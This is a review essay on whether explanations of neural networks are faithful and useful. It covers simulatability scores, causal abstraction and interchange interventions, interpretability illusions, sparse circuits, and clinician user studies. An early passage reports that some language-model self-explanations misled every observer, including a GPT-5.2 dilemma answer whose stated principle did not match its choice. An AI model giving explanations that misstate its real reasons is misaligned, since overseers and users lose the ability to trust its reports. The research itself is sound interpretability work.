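Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Earlier studies often tested these explanations by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the explanation mentioned using it. Such hints mislead newer models less often, so these tests have fewer cases to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

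In the experiment, a model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second language model, acting as the observer, sees this answer and a description of a similar patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the observer's accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

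$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 possible points, so it scores 0.3.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five observers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and both came from the dataset, which avoided the artificial inputs of the deletion tests. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Average scores by dataset ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

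Some explanations, about 6% to 15% depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its stated principle evidently didn't determine its choice.

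Any convincing explanation might help an observer, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

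The models' own explanations did better in every family, which the paper takes as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though their writers had no access to the computation they were explaining. These writers may often have guessed correctly, since different models may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. Even so, most of the score reflects information an outsider could supply.

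### Faithfulness as agreement with interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the model or its input. Their definition has two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of each intervention in a specified family. If $\hat\Delta$ is the change in an output score that the explanation implies and $\Delta$ is the change that occurs, then

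$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the tolerance. Suppose an explanation credits "striped" with 1.5 points of the score for the word "zebra". If switching that concept off lowers the score by 1.3, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.25 but fails with one of 0.1. The tolerance makes it possible to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for these interventions. This responds directly to the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues built a language model called Steerling-8B and trained it on texts with randomly masked words, so masking a word later is nothing new to it. They also gave it a layer of named concepts just before the output. The score of a possible next token $y$ is a sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder:

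$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Because the score is a sum, removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly the stated amount. The sum describes only the last step, not how the earlier layers determined whether a concept was present. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that their whole model is transparent.

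An explanation can also give the right numbers but use the wrong name for a variable, as with leakage in the okapi model. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation that cites this variable can correctly predict the effect of changing it, which they call causal faithfulness. But it lacks semantic faithfulness, because the name "sports" leaves out the information about gender.

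Requiring validity as part of the definition of faithfulness seems too strict. If an explanation of an ordinary network correctly predicts what happens when someone sets an activation to a value that never occurred in training, it describes the network correctly, even if the result has little bearing on normal use. Validity is easier to defend as a rule about which interventions are good evidence of how a model normally works.

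### A false story that predicts well

Both definitions involve prediction. The one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concerns the model's answers to new questions, while Madsen and colleagues' definition concerns what happens when someone changes the variables that an explanation cites.

Take the classifier that relies on dry grass, and suppose that it explains its labels by stripes. An observer uses this explanation to predict its labels for 100 related photographs:

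| Photographs | Number | Network's label | Label predicted from "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras on dry grass | 48 | Zebra | Zebra |
| Other animals elsewhere | 47 | Not zebra | Not zebra |
| Horses on dry grass | 3 | Zebra | Not zebra |
| Zebras in snow | 2 | Not zebra | Zebra |

The false story predicts 95 labels correctly. If the observer would have got 70 right without it, the story scores (0.95 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.83. The true story, "dry grass", scores 1. Without the five unusual photographs, both stories would predict every label correctly, so no test of this kind could distinguish them. Drawing the related cases from real data keeps them realistic, but it also preserves the coincidences that let a false story predict correctly.

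The paper holds that a faithful explanation should help with prediction. It doesn't follow that an explanation that helps is faithful, yet the paper calls an explanation that allows perfect prediction perfectly faithful. In that case its measure equates faithfulness with predictive success, although the paper concedes elsewhere that better predictions alone don't confirm that an explanation gives the model's true criteria. The measure is more convincing when an explanation fails, as GPT-5.2's did, but even then a good explanation can score badly because the model answers inconsistently.

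A defender could reply that the observer needs harder cases that separate stripes from grass, as Harding recommends. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation. In their imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model infers gender from profession only if the unit stands for "doctor", and only sentences outside the training data, such as one about a female doctor, can show which it is. They want explanations to make risky predictions about such cases, as scientific theories do.

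Testing an explanation on harder cases can show that it is false, but some false explanations predict the correct output for every possible input. Suppose a program uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$ to add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and someone explains that it adds them one at a time. Both methods give 5,050 for $n = 100$, and they agree for every other $n$ too, so the explanation predicts every output even though it is false. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but these two methods are a counterexample.

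An intervention inside the program would reveal the mistake. If the story were true, the program would have a running total that reached 55 after ten steps, and adding 1 to it would raise the final answer to 5,051. But the program has no running total to change. Tests of causal abstraction check whether the steps in an explanation match the steps in a network in this way.

A zoologist whose photographs all come from the same reserve may not care whether the explanation based on stripes is true, as long as it usually predicts the network's labels. The same explanation would predict labels poorly for a zoo in a snowy country. Joshi and colleagues describe a long tradition of judging explanations by their purpose in this way, and contrast it with their own demand for identifiability.

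The stricter accounts of faithfulness also depend partly on purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful, and someone has to choose the tolerance and the interventions in the definition by Madsen and colleagues. The zoologist may reasonably accept five errors in a hundred where a hospital would not. But what counts as an error depends on how the network works. If a classifier relies on grass, an explanation based on stripes is wrong even if the zoologist finds it good enough.

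## When a concept-level account matches the network's computation

An explanation can predict every output and still describe the wrong steps, as with the program that uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$. Causal abstraction is a way to check the steps. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the model affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present this in *Causal Abstraction* as a common theory for many methods, including sparse autoencoders, concept removal and steering. Causal abstraction is the strictest test of a concept-level explanation, because every intermediate variable in the explanation must correspond to something in the network that has the right effects.

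### Copying a stored sum from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone explains that it adds $a$ and $b$ first and then adds $c$. Written as a causal model, the explanation has one intermediate variable, $S$, and an output, $Y$:

$$S = a + b, \qquad Y = S + c$$

This is the high-level model. The researcher also needs a map from its variables to parts of the network. The model's inputs and output map directly to the network's, and $S$ maps to a location inside the network, such as one unit in the second layer.

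An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher runs the network on the source input and saves the activation at the chosen place. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replaces the activation at that place with the saved one, and lets the later layers finish the calculation. Making the same swap in the high-level model gives the answer the network should produce if the explanation is right.

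With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the stored sum $a + b$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so copying the source's sum into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. A second network might add $b$ and $c$ first and store that sum in the same place. It would store 5 for the base and 12 for the source, so the same swap would give 1 + 12 = 13.

| | Base (1, 2, 3) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Base with the source's stored value |
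|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Network that stores $a + b$ | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Network that stores $b + c$ | 6 | 16 | 13 |

Both networks add correctly, so their ordinary outputs can't show the difference between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual test of whether a part is necessary as removing the part and checking whether the behaviour disappears. That test can't show the difference either, because removing the stored sum would ruin the addition in both networks.

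A single pair of inputs may not be enough. If the source were (4, 5, 6), the second network would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs for which the network gives the high-level model's answer after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the first network scores 1, and the second scores about 0.067 by coincidence.

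Explanations of large networks rarely fit perfectly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models aim for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the criteria for a match. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats interchange accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. But a score of 0.8 could mean that the explanation is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that swaps occasionally fail for every kind of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by sorting inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always work, then trains a classifier to recognise the groups among new inputs. Such groups could reveal, for example, that a network adds $a$ and $b$ first only when their sum is below 10.

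### Learning where a network stores a variable

A network can store a sum $S$ across several units. Suppose two units hold $3S + 4c$ and $4S - 3c$, and the later layers multiply the first by 7, add the second and divide by 25. The result is always $S + c$. The base input has $S = 3$ and $c = 3$, which gives activations (21, 3), and the source input has $S = 9$ and $c = 7$, which gives (55, 15). If one unit stored $S$, copying its activation from the source to the base would produce $9 + 3 = 12$. Copying the first unit alone produces 15.52, and copying the second alone produces 6.48, so neither unit stores $S$.

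The sum does have a direction of its own, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The value of $c$ lies along the direction at right angles to it. We can therefore copy only the source's score along $v$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The source scores 45 and the base scores 15, so the edited activations are (21, 3) + 30 × (0.6, 0.8) = (39, 27). The output is then (7 × 39 + 27)/25 = 12, as the explanation predicts.

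Nobody knows in advance which direction in a trained network corresponds to a high-level variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction. DAS starts with a guess, performs interchange interventions along that direction, and compares the network's outputs with the high-level model's. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to bring the outputs closer together, while the network's weights stay fixed. DAS can also learn several directions, at right angles to each other, for one variable. The user still has to propose the high-level model and, in the original version, choose the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, describes a version that learns this number too.

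The first experiments with DAS yielded perfect matches for two concepts: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the representation of entailment consisted of representations of the individual words, so copying it may have carried over the words rather than the relation between them. The representation of equality did not break down in this way. A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), applies DAS to the language model Llama and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

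### Edits that create the effect they seem to find

DAS searches for a direction that changes the answer in the predicted way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

The argument combines two directions with different defects. In a simple example, a model completes sentences about landmarks, and one of its layers has two units. The first unit is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. This layer therefore plays no part in choosing the city.

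Now copy the Eiffel Tower's score along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) into the run on the Colosseum. The activations (−1, 0) become

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second unit is now active and pushes the answer towards "Paris". The edit activated a dormant pathway, although it looks as if it changed a stored fact about the landmark. Copying both units in full would have left the second at 0 and the answer unchanged.

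Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model completing sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave the ball to". Using DAS, they found a single direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, though an earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They also showed that editing weights to change a fact can work through a dormant pathway, which could explain why such edits had succeeded even in layers that didn't seem to store the fact. But they don't reject DAS. Elsewhere in the same model, they used it to find a direction for the position of the names that other experiments confirmed.

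Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The addition example illustrates their first point. Suppose one unit stores $a + b$, another stores $c$, and the output is the sum of the two units, as the explanation claims. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (1, 3, 2), copying the first unit correctly changes the answer from 6 to 7. But the first unit's direction is also an equal mixture of two other directions. One measures the sum of the units, which determines the output but is 6 for both inputs. The other measures their difference, which varies between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. For this pair, a correct explanation therefore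 has the same form as the illusion.

Testing more inputs distinguishes the two cases, because the adding network's total varies from one input to the next, whereas the landmark model's second unit stays at 0 until someone intervenes. A successful edit is therefore better evidence if researchers also show that the part of the direction that later layers use varies when no one intervenes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the broader problem that interventions can produce activations unlike those a network normally has.

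### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Even if every edit uses a pathway active in normal use, several explanations might pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

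Méloux and colleagues first listed the possible circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 maps with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

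One unit can be interpreted in two ways. A unit that adds two binary inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible cases. With a cut-off of 0.5 it detects that at least one input is on, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it detects that both are.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

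The larger counts come from a weak test. A circuit only had to give the right outputs by itself, and its units only had to fit some consistent set of gates. The 159 maps are stronger evidence because they passed interchange interventions. But XOR has only four inputs, which make only 16 pairs of base and source, ignoring the small amounts of noise added to the inputs. A language model allows far more tests, which might rule out more of the candidates, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

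The result weakens the case for treating an explanation as the only correct one because it passes the tests. Preferring the smallest circuit would leave fewer candidates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a circuit. They suggest borrowing more from the theory of causal abstraction by requiring explanations to account for all of the network's states, with causal evidence to justify any omission. Someone who only wants to predict and control the network may not need a unique explanation.

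Having multiple explanations is also harmless in some cases. Joshi and colleagues require only that evidence identify a class of equivalent explanations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines such a class as all the maps that lead to the same interpretation. For example, if a network stores copies of $a + b$ in two places, a map to either copy gives the same account of how the network adds. The two XOR algorithms are not equivalent, because they describe different steps.

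### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS rotates the activations, which is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

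- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has units in the right order for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works as follows for the network that stores $b + c$ and the false claim that it stores $a + b$. Every input has its own activations, so a complicated enough map can recover the input from them, put $a + b$ in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. For the base (1, 2, 3), that coordinate is 3. When the researcher replaces it with 9, the map must translate the edited coordinates back into activations. It can send them to any activations that make the later layers output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. The network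 then gives the predicted answer, but only because the map contains the right result for every combination of coordinate values, like a lookup table.

Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps. They tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Their proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other person's name. With non-linear maps, it reached perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an elaborate map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

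The choice of map also changed where in the network a variable seemed to be. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the first two layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. For one algorithm in the vector task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The learned map for the language model also failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard. Repeating the search on a network with random weights is another, because accuracy there can't be evidence of a learned algorithm.

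The proof refutes the idea that the map merely translates between the network and the explanation. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents it from acting as a lookup table, but this relies on the linear representation hypothesis. A linear map can copy the whole plane in which a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it would miss a variable that a network encodes only in the size of its activations. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the scores of these maps rise as a model learns, but they admit that they can't justify this preference formally. In some cases, even linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map in advance, so it can't adapt to the desired answers.

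Probes raised the same difficulty, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never learned. The linear restriction seems to me a reasonable default, as long as researchers state it as part of the claim. An experiment can refute the claim that the network stores $a + b$ along a line, whereas the claim that it stores $a + b$ in some form is true of almost any network that receives both numbers.

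### Small networks built to be explained

These objections concern networks that researchers try to explain after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained language models to have simpler computations. As the models trained on Python code, the researchers repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit was connected to few others.

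They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it when every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

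Gao and colleagues then spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

| Task | Circuit | Connections between its main parts and the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 connections | 41, including the 9 used |
| Close a flat or nested list | 7 nodes, 4 connections | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
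| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 channels in two attention heads | 100 |

In the first circuit, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first unit's output to find the mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the string.

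The circuit for lists detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Both errors occurred, and long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes they hadn't yet seen.

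Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fall short of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. The test replaces activations in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. Values with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable. Suppose a network computes $a + b + c$ and stores only $a + b$ in one place. For the input (1, 2, 3), the activation there can be swapped for the one from (0, 3, 8), because $a + b$ is 3 in both cases, and the answer should remain 6. If that place stored $b + c$ instead, the swap would give 12. The test also requires that any part considered irrelevant under the explanation can take any value it had during training without affecting the result.

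The sparse circuits met the first condition for only some tasks. Mean ablation is a weaker test of the second, because it tries only the average value. In early experiments, tests that used the full range of values were much harder to pass. Gao and colleagues argue that using only the average loses little, since unusual activations should harm a circuit more often than help it. They also found that swapping activations between paired prompts can miss part of a circuit. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the swaps couldn't reveal the part that copies the name. An interchange test likewise can't detect a variable that never differs between the base and source inputs.

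*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in OpenAI's coding model and others, and could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), however, reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but not its computation.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 units each, 14 of the circuits gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. Removing the circuit cut the word's probability at least fivefold in 11 cases. For some prompts, the circuit was enough to produce the word, but much of the word's probability remained after the circuit was removed. Other pathways apparently supported the same word, so the circuit alone would only partly explain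 those predictions.

The main obstacle to using sparse models more widely is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Even in the small models, concepts in the more complex tasks were often spread over several units that also had other functions.

To explain an existing dense model, researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with linear "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In a preliminary test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The edits show that a bridge can transfer a useful change to the dense model,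 but the dense model might still perform the task through different steps from the sparse model's.

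## Usefulness to the people who receive the explanation

The usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it and what that person has to do next. Researchers at OpenAI needed about a day to work out each of three small circuits in their sparse models. A dermatologist seeing a patient doesn't have that long, and a diagram of connected units wouldn't help her decide whether to follow a model's diagnosis.

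Holmberg and colleagues use the psychologist Denis Hilton's 1990 definition of explanation as a conversation in which someone explains something to someone. They observe that research on explainable AI pays less attention to who gives the explanation, who receives it and why that person needs it.

### What people ask for

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He found that people's questions are usually contrastive. Someone who asks why a network chose "zebra" often wants to know why it didn't choose "horse". The stripes answer that question and the four legs don't, even if both raised the "zebra" score. People are also selective, and are satisfied with one or two causes of an event rather than expecting all of them.

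Most of this research studied people explaining things to other people, so its findings may not apply to explanations from software. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared attributions with simple rules and with counterfactuals, which state how a case would have to differ for the model to give another answer. Counterfactuals are the most openly contrastive of the three, but clinicians agreed more strongly that attributions helped them understand the model. The average rating was 0.74 for attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. The difference is small, and the clinicians were rating how well they thought they understood the model, which may differ from how well they did.

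A selective explanation can also leave out too much. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that physicians unanimously objected to using simple rules to explain a system for setting ventilators. The physicians, one of whom commented "False security," feared that the rules would make the system look simpler than it was and that less experienced colleagues would learn false medical rules from them.

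### What each person has to do

Suppose a network that checks photographs of skin lesions has learned to rely partly on the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious lesion. Four people might each need an explanation of its output for a different task.

| Person | Task | An explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find the fault and remove it | Rulers raise the "malignant" score, because most training photographs with rulers showed cancers |
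| Clinician | Decide whether to follow the advice for this patient, and justify the decision | This score owes more to the ruler than to the lesion's border |
| Patient | Understand the decision and perhaps contest it | Without the ruler, the system wouldn't have flagged the lesion |
| Regulator | Decide whether the system may stay in use | How often rulers cause errors, and for which patients |

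*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly distinguishes developers, who can use details of a model's mechanism, from clinicians, who need reasons in terms of a patient's features, and policymakers, who need summaries of the whole system. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, adds that clinicians must be able to justify a decision to their patients as well as to themselves.

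In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, experienced gastroenterologists gave feedback on explanations of a network that detects diseases in images of the gut. Their feedback indicated that the explanations weren't ready for clinical use, but the study concluded that they could still help developers.

### Three kinds of evaluation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three kinds. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task, as when dermatologists diagnose lesions. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that people without special training can do. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a measurable stand-in, such as the number of concepts in an explanation, and involves no people.

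The last kind takes the fewest resources, but it depends on a link between the stand-in and what people can do, which only studies with people can establish. In 2022, Colin and colleagues tested one such link with 1,150 online participants, who used attribution maps to learn how image classifiers behaved and then predicted the classifiers' answers to new images. The maps helped when a classifier relied on a misleading background, but not when it made errors on a large and varied set of photographs. Scores on common faithfulness tests poorly predicted which maps helped people.

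Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found similarly mixed results in 2020, when they tested five kinds of explanation on text and on tables of data. LIME helped people predict a model's answers for the tables. An approach based on similar examples helped them predict how a change to the input would affect the answer. They found little clear evidence that the other methods helped, and people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them.

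An explanation may help people predict a model without helping them make better decisions with it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from models about as accurate as the people themselves. People and models together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

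### Concepts that users can inspect and change

These earlier studies mostly tested attributions and examples. A concept bottleneck model might do better, because its users can see and correct the concepts behind its answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 online participants. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people identified birds as one of two sparrow species. The models used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant received one of four kinds of support at random and judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong.

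| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people who had no support. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the label, so the label may account for most of the gain.

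Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based on two results, that concepts can improve on a bare label under some conditions. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. On the birds, 30 of the 86 people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding those 30 raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, a barely significant improvement on the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

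The second comparison is weak because leaving those people out undoes the random assignment. The label-only group had nothing to change, so its less active members couldn't be excluded in the same way. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it probably explains some of it. If all 86 people averaged 83% and the 56 active ones averaged 86%, the other 30 averaged about 77%. Those 30 saw the same labels and concepts as the group that couldn't change anything, which averaged 82%, so they may have been less careful.

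Corrections by real users may also achieve less than simulated ones. In the earlier study of knee X-rays, the experimenters supplied the true values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images each and could adjust the concepts. Seven of them made 93 adjustments, and only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments often made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Participants who made adjustments diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, and the others 78.0%. With 12 participants and no group that worked without the model, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

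Furby and colleagues also asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with advice from one of two models. With the more accurate model, players who saw its concepts, such as the dealer's first card, chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only its advice. These groups had about 13 people each, and the benefit of seeing the concepts across both models was only just significant in a one-sided test. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant improvement.

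### Clinical studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, looks more encouraging. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But many of the studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians had AI assistance that included attribution maps, but the assistance might have worked as well without the maps.

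Explanations can also affect trust and accuracy differently. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a 116-participant study of a system that pointed out features dermatologists already look for. The system increased clinicians' trust in it and their confidence in their diagnoses, but didn't make them more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy did improve in a later eye-tracking study, so it remains unclear whether such explanations improve accuracy even for melanoma.

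Some of the disagreement may come from differences between clinicians. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that marked features of the image they were reading than with ones based on typical cases. The type of explanation also affected how much the radiologists relied on the AI, largely without their noticing.

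### Persuasion

Critics of usefulness as a goal object that it rewards whatever makes people agree. A useful explanation may be hard to tell from a persuasive one if people can rely on a system more without noticing why. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 healthcare professionals in which high confidence scores from an AI made the participants trust it more and diagnose less accurately. A confidence score explains very little, but an explanation that uses plausible concepts could have the same effect.

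A common type of user study can't detect whether explanations make wrong predictions sound right. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers judged whether explanations described the image and had a clear causal connection to the prediction, but they saw only images that the model had classified correctly. A method that made every prediction sound right would therefore have scored very well.

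Researchers can answer the objection by using tasks with a known right answer and including cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this with photographs of products that may be faulty. Its 32 participants said whether each prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The paper counts an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was correct. Its concept-based system had the lowest rate of misleading explanations of the three systems compared, at 3.1%.

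However, if researchers report only overall accuracy, they can't tell whether an explanation helps people judge a model's answers. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 cases with two possible answers. Without explanations, people accept 60 of its 80 right answers and reject 8 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 68 cases right. A persuasive explanation then makes them accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They now accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so they get 74 cases right. Their accuracy has risen by 6 percentage points, even though they can no longer tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

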